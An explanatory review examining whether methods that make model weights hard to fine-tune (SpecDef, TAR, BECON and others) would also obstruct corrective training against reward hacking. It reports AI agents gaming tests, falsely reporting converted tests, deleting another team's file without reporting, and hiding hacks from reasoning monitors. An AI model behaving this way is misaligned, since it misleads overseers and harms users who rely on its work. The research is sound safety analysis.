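# How making a model resist relearning reward hacking can also block later corrective training

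## Why a corrected model may relapse, and why it will need more training

Reward hacking, as NIST (the US government's standards institute) uses the term, is when a model converges on an unintended solution that earns a high reward. Developers teach language models much of their skill at coding and other long tasks through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer who finds reward hacking can retrain the model to remove it, but a short further round of training can bring it back.

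Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hard to change. But the developer will probably want to change those weights again, and a method that prevents relapse may also make later corrections harder. No published study appears to have corrected a model's reward hacking, made the model hard to retrain, and then tried to correct it again. Most of the evidence comes from related research on harmful fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a safe model to do harm, and on unlearning, which tries to delete chosen knowledge from a model.

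### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking is easiest to see in coding. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, gives a coding agent a folder with a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs the solution against them. The agent may read, edit and run everything in the folder. It is supposed to write a program that solves the problem, but it can instead submit one that looks up the expected answers in the test file, or edit the testing files so that every test passes. Either shortcut earns a full score for a useless program. To help catch these shortcuts, the benchmark withholds a random 30% of the original test cases (at most ten) without telling the agent. A program that passes the visible cases but fails the hidden ones has probably copied its answers.

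Similar behaviour turns up in ordinary work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. In one session, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. This is reward hacking only in a loose sense, because the session had no training reward, but it looks like a habit that a reward based on passing tests would teach. Severe cases of overselling success appeared in around 2% of sessions.

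The most current comparison across models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. Its reward hacking score covers 20 models and is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

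The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
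| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best models now cheat rarely in these tests, but even the lowest score is above zero, and scores vary widely. Such counts may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to read agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Cheating also affects more than test scores. InternetUA cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

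A low score in the table describes a model as its developer shipped it, and doesn't show how quickly the cheating would return if someone trained the model further.

### Fine-tuning, relapse and obstruction

Training works by measuring an error and nudging the weights to shrink it. The measure is the loss, a number that is high when the model's output is far from what the trainer wants. The gradient of the loss records, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Gradient descent, the standard method, moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction and repeats:

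θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient. The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The model learns very slowly if η is very small, while a very large η makes the steps overshoot and damage abilities the model already had.

Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a model that has already had its main training, usually with far less data. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, while reinforcement learning trains it on its own attempts, weighted by their scores. Corrective training is further training meant to remove a fault the model has learned. For the agent that edits its tests, it might use examples in which an agent leaves the tests alone and reports that one still fails. Relearning happens when the trained-out behaviour returns as the model is fine-tuned again.

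One likely reason a corrected model relearns reward hacking quickly is that correction leaves the underlying skill in place. An agent that no longer tampers with tests can still open and edit a test file, and a coding model needs that ability to program well. Correction makes the agent less ready to use the skill to cheat, and a small change to the weights may be enough to reverse this.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, review evidence that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in relatively safe models even when the data are benign. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most make them harder to undo. They also compare attempts to filter dangerous material out of the original training data. Removing a whole field of science or engineering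 seems to give fairly durable protection, but targeting simple propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests, does not. Reward hacking looks more like a propensity than a body of knowledge. If so, a developer cannot expect to prevent it just by filtering the training data, which is part of the appeal of making the weights themselves resistant.

Obstruction is a change to the weights that makes fine-tuning slow or unstable. It differs from removing a behaviour, and a model can pass a test for one while failing a test for the other. To test removal, developers count how often the model currently hacks. To test obstruction, they fine-tune the model toward hacking and count the steps until it relapses. If a model never hacks but relapses after 50 steps, its developer has removed the behaviour, at least as far as tests can detect, but has not obstructed relearning. Another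 model might hack in 5% of runs and have weights that hardly respond to training, so that the rate is still 5% after 10,000 steps whether the trainer is pushing it up or down. This combination of strong obstruction and remaining hacking is a real concern for methods such as SpecDef, which slow training of every kind.

### The training still to come

A corrected model may later undergo three kinds of training. Alignment fine-tuning, which includes corrective training, changes how the model behaves, either because the developer has found a fault or because it now wants different behavior. Benign customization is harmless fine-tuning by a user or customer who needs the model for a particular task or domain, done on downloaded weights or through the developer's fine-tuning service. Capability updates are further training by the developer to make the model more capable. They make relapse harder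 to block, because an update that uses reinforcement learning on graded tasks puts the model back in the conditions that teach reward hacking. The same training run could produce both the improvement the developer wants and the hacking it is trying to prevent.

Two events in October 2026 illustrate why models need alignment fine-tuning. On 13 October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions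 associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the frequency of hacking words stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

This small run didn't produce a production model, so Google had no released system to repair. If the same accident had happened in a model being prepared for customers, someone checking its reasoning would have seen far fewer mentions of shortcuts and might well have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the developer had obstructed the weights then, it would have protected a model that hacked more than before and hid it better. Developers can learn late that a correction has failed, so they need to be able to train the model again.

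The other case involved no fault. On 29 October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The new version groups its guidance under five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists further changes, including new guidance on context and oversight, adjusted defaults for some behaviours, and the removal of much of the detailed style guidance.

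Revising the Model Spec does not change a model's weights. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and said it was exploring new training methods. It is hard to judge from outside how much retraining this will take. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar", which suggests adjustment more than overhaul. Even a small change in intended behaviour still has to be taught to the model, usually by fine-tuning.

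The revised Spec adds a principle of cooperating with human monitoring, correction and shutdown, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026). This is a requirement on conduct, so a model could meet it perfectly, accepting every instruction to stop or change course, even if fine-tuning barely changed its weights.

A developer can sometimes restore an earlier version of a model instead of retraining it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after external evaluators found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues use the episode to show what a developer can do while it keeps the weights to itself; nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Going back also requires an earlier version that was good enough, which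 OpenAI had for GPT-4o. When a company changes its mind about what good behaviour is, as OpenAI did in October, there may be no earlier version that fits.

### Four conditions for a good defence, and what they leave out

Researchers use the term immunization for making models hard to fine-tune toward harm. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) proposed four conditions for a successful defence. They assume the attacker has a safe model and a harmful dataset, and can run only a limited number of training steps, T. M is the original model and M* is the immunized one.

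To define resistance, the defender picks a measure of harmfulness f and a maximum acceptable level φ. Strong resistance means that f stays at or below φ however many steps the attacker trains the model. Weak resistance means only that pushing f above φ takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. For reward hacking, f could be the cheating rate on a set of coding tasks and φ could be, say, 2%. Rosati and colleagues want testers to try learning rates from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, since a defence that holds at one learning rate may fail at another.

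**Stability** requires the immunized model to perform about as well as the original on harmless tasks before any fine-tuning: g(M) ≈ g(M*), where g measures performance on a reference dataset.

A defence has to generalize because the defender will not have the attacker's exact data. A defence built on one set of harmful examples has to hold against a different set, which may come from the same domain or, in the harder case, from another. For example, a defence built on examples of test-editing might have to hold against training that teaches a model to copy expected answers.

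Trainability means that the immunized model should still learn from harmless data, reaching about the same performance as the original in about the same number of steps. If the two models need t₁ and t₂ steps, the requirement is |t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε for a small tolerance ε.

Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still safe from harmful fine-tuning. They still recommend keeping models trainable, partly because people with harmless purposes would otherwise have a strong motive to break the defence.

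A model could pass tests of all four conditions and still resist a later correction. Trainability is defined in terms of an "arbitrarily chosen harmless dataset", which arguably includes corrective data, since an example of an agent leaving its tests alone is harmless. But a tester picks only a few tasks, and the paper suggests ones where models improve a lot with training, such as turning text into structured data. Success on these is weak evidence about training on data that concern the behaviour the defence targets. A defence might leave learning on the structured-data task unaffected but slow every update that bears on test-editing, including updates that would reduce it. The demand for generalization could make this worse by favouring defences that cover a wider range of behaviour related to the known hacks.

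The framework also assumes that the model is already safe when the defender immunizes it. None of its conditions addresses whether an existing harmful tendency can still be reduced. This assumption is hard to meet for reward hacking, because every model in the table above still cheats some of the time.

The measurements from Gray Swan and Google are direct evidence about reward hacking. The four conditions, and the claim that enough fine-tuning undoes any safeguard, come from research on harmful fine-tuning, and two differences limit how far they apply to reward hacking. Rosati and colleagues consider only supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning to future work, while reward hacking typically arises in reinforcement learning. Their attacker also has a small budget, whereas a developer correcting its own model can usually run many more training steps. A delay long enough to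 defeat an attacker might therefore only make correction slower and more expensive for the developer, provided that training the obstructed model remains stable.

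## Methods that slow every kind of training

Some methods protect a model by making all fine-tuning difficult, whatever the training data. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents the clearest example, SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), which is designed to hinder harmful fine-tuning of models that anyone can download. SpecDef exploits a weakness of gradient descent, which slows down when the loss curves much more sharply in one direction than in others.

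### Why high curvature slows gradient descent

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Where it is high, even a modest step can overshoot, so the trainer has to use a small learning rate. Because plain gradient descent applies one learning rate to every weight, a single sharply curved direction slows learning in all the others.

A loss with only two weights, u and v, is enough to show the effect:

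L(u, v) = ½(λu² + (v − v*)²)

Here v controls the behaviour that the trainer wants to change, and v* is its target value. The other weight, u, has nothing to do with that behaviour, but the loss has curvature λ along u and only 1 along v. The condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, is therefore λ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

u_new = (1 − ηλ) · u

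v_new − v* = (1 − η) · (v − v*)

The first line limits the learning rate. If η is above 2/λ, the factor (1 − ηλ) is below −1, so any error in u changes sign and grows at every step. At η = 1/λ, u reaches its best value in one step, and the share of the original error in v that remains after k steps is:

(1 − 1/λ)^k

Closing 90% of the gap takes about 230 steps when λ = 100 and about 23,000 when λ = 10,000.

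The target v* does not appear in this formula. Suppose v = 0 is a model that leaves its tests alone and v = 1 is one that edits them whenever it can. With λ = 10,000, training a corrected model toward hacking takes about 23,000 steps to move v from 0 to 0.9, and training a hacking model toward good behaviour takes just as many to move v from 1 to 0.1.

Better optimization can make training much faster, but a higher λ still slows it by the same amount in both directions. *Why Momentum Really Works*, a tutorial in the online journal Distill, derives the best settings for losses of this shape. The best fixed learning rate only halves the number of steps. Momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, in effect replaces the condition number with its square root. In the long run, it closes 90% of the remaining gap about every 12 steps at λ = 100 and about every 115 steps at λ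 = 10,000.

The two-weight example is a better guide to the direction of the effect in real networks than to its size. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the classical guarantee that the loss falls steadily as long as η stays below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In a neural network, though, the curvature changes as the weights move, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that large-scale training often crosses this limit without becoming unstable. Staying safely below the limit also slows training. In one experiment in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate that never reached the limit and 1,000 steps at a larger one.

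### How SpecDef raises curvature

Rosati and colleagues considered three ways to slow fine-tuning. The first is to trap the model in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks and very hard to find. The second is to move the weights far from the attacker's target, which doesn't work well because pre-trained weights already lie close to good settings for most tasks. The remaining option was to change the curvature of the loss.

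They support the choice with two standard results about the number of training steps, k. Both depend on the smoothness constant, here written β to keep it apart from the loss, which is at least as large as the largest curvature. The first covers gradient descent on any smooth loss:

k ≥ (β · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε²

In words, the number of steps that guarantees a gradient no larger than ε grows with the square of β and with the square of the distance between the starting weights θ₀ and the point θ* where training settles. The second result covers a more favourable case, a bowl-shaped loss and Nesterov's accelerated method, which is a form of momentum:

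k ≥ √(2β · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

This is the number of steps that guarantees a loss within ε of the minimum, and it grows only with the square root of β. Making β 10,000 times larger multiplies the first figure by 100 million and this one by about 100.

Both formulas give a number of training steps that is certain to be enough. They don't rule out a particular model learning in fewer, so the case for SpecDef rests mainly on its experiments. The formulas do suggest why it would be hard to slow a relapse into reward hacking without also slowing a correction. The two may lie at different distances from the current weights, but a larger β raises the number of steps given for both.

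To raise curvature, SpecDef edits the weight matrices directly. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and its singular values are the stretching factors. Rosati and colleagues prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least a product of several terms, one of which is the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. The other terms depend on the data and on how neighbouring matrices line up. Unless one of them is close to zero, inflating that singular value forces the curvature up. The procedure has four steps:

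1. Choose a few weight matrices. Most of the language-model experiments used five, picked at random from the types on which the method works best.
2. Decompose each matrix as θ = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the corresponding directions.
3. Multiply the largest singular values (the top 25 in these experiments) by a large number α. This turns Σ into Σ̃ and the matrix into θ′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ.
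4. Insert a compensating layer, UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ, which shrinks the same directions by the same factor.

Multiplying the two new matrices gives θ, so the model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding error, and its benchmark scores barely change. Editing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model takes under 15 seconds.

The same trick with single numbers shows why training suffers. Suppose a weight of 2 is replaced by two weights, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 2. If a training step raises the second weight by 0.0001, the product doubles to 4. The same increase would have changed the original weight by only 0.005%. Training therefore has to take far smaller steps to be safe.

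A trainer can shrink the steps only so far before the updates become too small to be useful. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models fail to learn at rates below about 10⁻⁶. SpecDef is meant to push the largest stable learning rate below the smallest useful one, leaving the trainer with no rate that works. They suggest starting with α at around one million, the reciprocal of 10⁻⁶, although much lower values were often enough in practice.

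None of the four steps uses training data, so the defender doesn't need examples of the behaviour to guard against, and nothing in the edit could distinguish relearning reward hacking from corrective training. The edit also doesn't change the model's current behaviour, including any reward hacking that remains.

### Tests on Llama and GPT-OSS

The main experiment used a version of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter open-weight model, from which an unlearning method called ELM had removed knowledge of dangerous biology. This version scored 20% on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning all the weights on about 1,000 of the questions and testing on 255 others. They did three runs at each of five learning rates, with at most 510 steps per run.

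A run stopped early if accuracy passed 60%, which counted as successful relearning, or if the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text doubled. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Rosati and colleagues treat a doubling as divergence, meaning that training has become unstable and wrecked the model.

A second experiment tested harmful fine-tuning on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model. The training data, from the BeaverTails dataset, paired harmful questions with harmful answers. A classifier then judged what share of the model's replies to 64 new questions were harmful, and the attack again counted as successful if that share passed 60%. Training used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them.

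The table gives the average number of steps before a run stopped and the average score at that point, for the lowest and highest learning rates in each experiment.

| Experiment | Learning rate | Unmodified model | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning | 10⁻⁶ | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42% (some runs diverged) | 13 steps, 20% (all diverged) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, relearning | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 steps, 65% | 10 steps, 22% (all diverged) | 10 steps, 19% (all diverged) |
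| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful fine-tuning | 10⁻⁴ | 580 steps, 61% | 16 steps, 67% (some runs diverged) | 10 steps, 26% (all diverged) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, harmful fine-tuning | 10⁻³ | 193 steps, 62% | 10 steps, 26% (all diverged) | 10 steps, 0% (all diverged) |

The short runs on the right collapsed, most by step 10. At α = 10,000, every run in both experiments diverged, whatever the learning rate. The Llama results changed little when Rosati and colleagues started from a model that had never gone through unlearning and so already knew much of the material. That fits the curvature argument, in which the obstruction doesn't depend on what the model has to learn.

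The necessary multiplier varies with the task. When the same group fine-tuned Llama on the BeaverTails data, α = 1,000,000 made every run diverge at the lower learning rates, but α = 10,000 did not.

### Slow training and ruined training

In the two-weight example, a patient trainer can always succeed eventually by taking more, smaller steps. Most SpecDef runs did not end this way, and the same example shows why. Suppose λ rises to 10,000 but the trainer keeps the learning rate at 0.01, which suited λ = 100. Each step then multiplies any error in u by −99, so an error of one millionth grows to about 96 in four steps. Each update does more damage than the last, rather than making slow progress.

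Rosati and colleagues tried to reteach Van Gogh's style to a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion that had lost the ability to imitate it. When they had applied SpecDef with α = 10,000 to 25 or more layers, the retrained model produced only black images.

They count such a collapse as a successful defence because an attacker wants a model that works. A developer doing corrective training also wants a working model, so the same collapse means the correction has failed. The developer can go back to a saved copy and lose only the cost of the run, but the original fault is still there.

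Because collapse cuts the runs short, the step counts are a poor measure of how much slower learning becomes. One entry that may show real slowing is Llama at α = 1,000 and the lowest learning rate, which averaged 176 steps with a standard deviation of 288. Those figures are consistent with two runs that collapsed at step 10 and a third that used all 510 steps without reaching 60%, whereas the unmodified model reached 60% in 120 steps. With more steps, the third run might have reached that target. The Llama experiments also did not test learning rates below 10⁻⁶, so it remains unclear whether very long training at a lower rate could correct a strongly obstructed model.

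A multiplier that is too low can speed up learning instead. Multiplying singular values by only 10 in 20 layers of an ordinary Llama-3-8B cut the time to learn the WMDP-bio material from 100 steps to 20, and no run diverged. Rosati and colleagues explain that the edit makes gradients larger, which speeds up learning as long as the steps remain stable. If reward hacking behaves the same way, a developer who sets α too low could make the model relapse faster than if it had been left unedited.

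One possible remedy is an optimizer that estimates curvature and adjusts its steps to it. Rosati and colleagues tried three on the unlearned Llama model: Sophia, AdaHessian and Muon. Muon did best, and at α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate it still relearned the material in 140 steps on average, without diverging. At α = 10,000 and the same learning rate, all its runs collapsed. One reason such optimizers can fail is that even a perfect adjustment works only if the curvature stays roughly constant over a step, and SpecDef can make the curvature change faster. Another is that much of the added curvature comes from interactions between weights, which an optimizer that treats each weight separately will miss.

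In one experiment, a small three-layer network learned to separate points on two intertwined spirals, a harmless task. With SpecDef applied, the best learning rate for Adam, the most widely used family of optimizers, fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and the network's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. With KFAC, an optimizer that corrects for curvature more thoroughly, accuracy fell from 84% to 62%. The experiment is tiny, but it is direct evidence that SpecDef obstructs harmless learning too.

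### An obstruction built in during pre-training

Stronger evidence about harmless data comes from a different method, Private Mask Pre-Training. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes it, for both commercial and safety reasons, as a way for developers to publish a model that works well as released but that outsiders cannot easily adapt.

After a short warm-up at the start of pre-training, the developer trains only the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and freezes the other 30% at their starting values. The developer then releases all the weights but keeps secret which ones it trained. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore changes both groups. Wang and colleagues assume that the loss is fairly flat along the trained weights and curved along the frozen ones, so changing the frozen weights disrupts what the model has learned.

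Their mathematical argument for this is only a sketch and is less informative than the measurements. It relies on the damage being proportional to η², but it also leaves in a term proportional to η without establishing its sign, and that term would dominate for small steps.

The researchers pre-trained models the size of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) with and without the mask, then fine-tuned each on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. One task is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Before fine-tuning, both models scored about 51% on it, roughly the same as guessing. Full fine-tuning raised the ordinary model to 79.4% and the masked one to only 63.8%, so the mask removed more than half of the improvement. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the ordinary model reached 71.2% after fine-tuning and the masked one 59.5%. The masked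 model scored only two points lower on a task about recognizing paraphrases, but on a small inference task it ended up worse than before fine-tuning.

Most of these models still learned something, unlike the Llama runs that collapsed under SpecDef. But the lost points mean they became harder to train, even on data unrelated to harm. Someone who holds the secret mask can recover some of those points. The method would also be awkward to use against reward hacking, because developers must adopt it at the start of pre-training, before they can know what faults the finished model will have.

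### What this means for a corrected reward hacker

Rosati and colleagues distinguish security, where a determined attacker is trying to break the defence, from safety, where there is no attacker and the aim is to prevent accidents. They suggest that methods like theirs could be useful for safety, for example to protect against reward hacking. They also concede that SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions". None of their experiments involves reinforcement learning or a model that hacks its reward, so their suggestion about reward hacking is untested.

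Together, the two statements imply that SpecDef has a narrow use. If it makes a round of reinforcement learning on coding tasks diverge, the model will learn neither to hack nor to code better from that round. The developer could get the same protection without SpecDef by cancelling the run. SpecDef would also make any existing hacking harder to train away.

SpecDef makes more sense when someone else will do the training. A company that releases a model's weights might worry that customers will accidentally revive the model's old habit of editing tests while fine-tuning it. SpecDef could prevent that, but it would also prevent the customers' fine-tuning. This might be acceptable for a finished model that nobody needs to adapt. Even then, it would stop accidents more reliably than attacks. Rosati and colleagues prove that someone who understands this kind of obstruction can undo it with effort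 that grows linearly with the size of the model.

If a model still has training ahead of it, an obstruction would have to slow the learning of reward hacking much more than it slows other learning. Rosati and colleagues suggest this might be possible by tying particular kinds of data to particular singular values, so that inflating those values would slow some training but not the rest.

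## Methods that aim to slow only one kind of training

SpecDef uses no data, so it cannot distinguish one kind of training from another. Three other methods start from examples of the training the developer wants to block, and change the weights so that training on similar data works poorly. They aim to slow the unwanted training while leaving other training alone. Researchers have tested them on harmful fine-tuning, unlearning and image classification, but not on reward hacking.

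### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which runs simulated attacks inside the defender's own training loop. The defender begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning or training to refuse harmful requests. Each round then has four steps:

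1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Compute a tamper-resistance loss on the attacked copy. This loss is low if the safeguard has survived.
3. Take the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights, and apply it to the original weights.
4. Add the gradient of a retain loss, which protects the model's behaviour on harmless text.

The third step is a shortcut. An exact gradient would have to trace how each original weight affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would cost too much in a model with billions of weights. The full objective is:

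minimize over θ: λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, E for an average over different attacks, and the two λs set the balance between resistance and normal behaviour. The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain(θ) = L_LM(θ) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting text. The other part penalizes the model if its internal activations h on harmless text x differ from those produced by θ₀, the weights before the simulated attacks began.

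How well the method works depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to push the attacker's own loss as high as possible, that loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then came back down. For dangerous knowledge, they got better results by maximizing entropy, which means training the model to still spread its predictions evenly over all possible next words after an attack.

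For refusals, the method uses a preference loss instead. The simulated attack trains a copy of the model to give a harmful answer, and the loss is low only if the copy still favours a refusal. This version would suit reward hacking best. The attack would train the copy to edit its tests, and the loss would be low only if the copy still favoured an honest solution.

The preference version of TAR was also less successful. In the original experiments on Llama-3-8B, models trained with TAR averaged 35% accuracy on dangerous biology questions after 26 fine-tuning attacks, compared with at least 61% for models trained with other unlearning methods. After five attacks on refusals, harmful prompts succeeded 64% of the time with TAR and 73% of the time with ordinary refusal training. If reward hacking is a propensity rather than a body of knowledge, the smaller gain on refusals is more relevant.

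These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiments also show how much TAR depends on anticipating the attack. An early version failed when the attacker trained on harmless text and then on biology. Adding that sequence to the simulated attacks cut accuracy after such attacks from 59% to 30%. Tamirisa and colleagues also found a bug that had made their test attacks reuse data orderings from the simulated ones. After they fixed it, the model still resisted for 500 steps, but by 1,000 steps its resistance varied from run to run.

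### Giving two tasks different curvature

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) shape the loss curvature directly instead of simulating attacks. They try to give the harmful task a high condition number and the harmless task a low one.

Their theory covers a simple linear model with two parts. A matrix θ, the feature extractor, transforms each input, and a final layer w turns the result into an answer. The attacker leaves θ alone and trains only a new final layer, a procedure called linear probing. The attacker's loss is:

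L(w) = ‖X_H θ w − Y‖²

X_H holds the harmful inputs and Y the answers the attacker wants. Apart from a constant factor, the curvature of this loss is:

H_H = θᵀ K_H θ, where K_H = X_Hᵀ X_H

The matrix K_H describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The harmless task has its own matrix, K_P, but uses the same θ. If K_H and K_P are different enough, the defender can choose a θ that makes the curvature very uneven for one task and nearly even for the other.

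Suppose the inputs have two features. The harmful inputs vary mostly along the first, so K_H has the values 10 and 1, and the harmless inputs vary mostly along the second, so K_P has the values 1 and 10. Both tasks start with a condition number of 10. The defender then stretches the first feature by √10, which multiplies its curvature by 10. The curvatures become 100 and 1 for the harmful task, and 10 and 10 for the harmless task. Closing 90% of the gap on the harmful task then takes about 230 steps instead of 22, by the step formula for gradient descent, while the harmless task needs one step.

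If both sets of inputs had varied mostly along the first feature, the same stretch would have raised both condition numbers to 100. Zheng and colleagues point out that when the two datasets' main directions of variation line up perfectly, in the same order of strength, no θ can make one task harder and the other easier. The method therefore needs the two tasks' inputs to vary in different directions. Different answers don't help, because Y does not appear in the formula for H_H, so two tasks with identical inputs and opposite answers have the same curvature.

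The training objective has three terms:

minimize over θ and ω: R_ill(H_H) + R_well(H_P) + L_P(ω, θ)

R_ill shrinks as the smallest of the harmful task's curvatures falls further below their average, and R_well shrinks as the harmless task's curvatures become more equal. L_P is the ordinary loss on the harmless task, which has its own final layer ω. In practice, each term also has a weight.

An experiment on housing data shows why the objective needs a separate term for the harmless task. Predicting sale prices stood in for the harmful task, and predicting lot sizes for the harmless one. With all three terms in the objective, the harmful task's condition number rose about 19-fold, while the harmless task's fell to about 5% of its starting value. With R_ill alone, the harmful task's condition number rose 90-fold, but the harmless task's also rose 72-fold. A method meant to slow training on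 one task can easily slow it on another unless the objective includes a term to prevent this.

The method also worked on image classifiers, though the effect was smaller. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, with recognizing car models as the "harmful" task, the condition number for the harmful task rose about eightfold and the one for the harmless task fell by two thirds.

Language models are a harder case, because someone who fine-tunes one usually changes much more than the final layer. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Llama-2-7B and found that it protected the model against harmful fine-tuning no better than ordinary safety training. They tested it as a comparison for their own method, BECON, so a better adaptation may be possible.

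### Why BECON adds a flattening term

Nguyen and colleagues also identify a gap in the theory behind the condition-number method. Its guarantee, like those behind SpecDef, only sets an upper limit on how long training can take, so an attack may still succeed much sooner.

A high condition number slows an attack only if the attack has to move the weights in the flatter directions. In the two-weight example used to explain SpecDef, the behaviour depended on v, the weight with low curvature, and took about 23,000 steps to change at a condition number of 10,000. If it had depended on u, the weight with high curvature, a single step at the same learning rate would have changed it.

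The size of the gradient gives a more direct limit. On a bowl-shaped loss, one step of gradient descent can reduce the loss by no more than:

L(θ_old) − L(θ_new) ≤ η · ‖∇L(θ_old)‖²

If the harmful loss has a tiny gradient at the released weights, the attacker's early steps barely reduce it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a high condition number and small gradients together keep the loss from falling quickly over many steps. Their proof assumes that gradients stay small along the attacker's whole path, but BECON flattens the loss only near the starting point. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have.

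Its objective is:

L_align + λ₁ · L_plateau + λ₂ · L_min − λ₃ · L_max

L_align trains the model to respond safely to harmful requests. L_plateau, the flattening term, measures how much the harmful loss L_H would fall if the attacker took one short step of fixed length ρ. This is roughly ρ · ‖∇L_H‖. The term is like TAR's rehearsal with only one step. BECON also gives extra weight to the harmful examples whose loss would change most.

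L_min and L_max are proxies for the smallest and largest curvature of the harmful loss, which would take far too much computation to calculate exactly. BECON splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes a gradient for each group. L_min is the squared length of the shortest gradient, and L_max is the squared length of the longest. Training lowers L_min and raises L_max.

A small gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful task and has little left to learn. L_align guards against this. Before any attack, the immunized model gave harmful replies to 0.67% of test questions, compared with 0.81% for a model given ordinary safety training.

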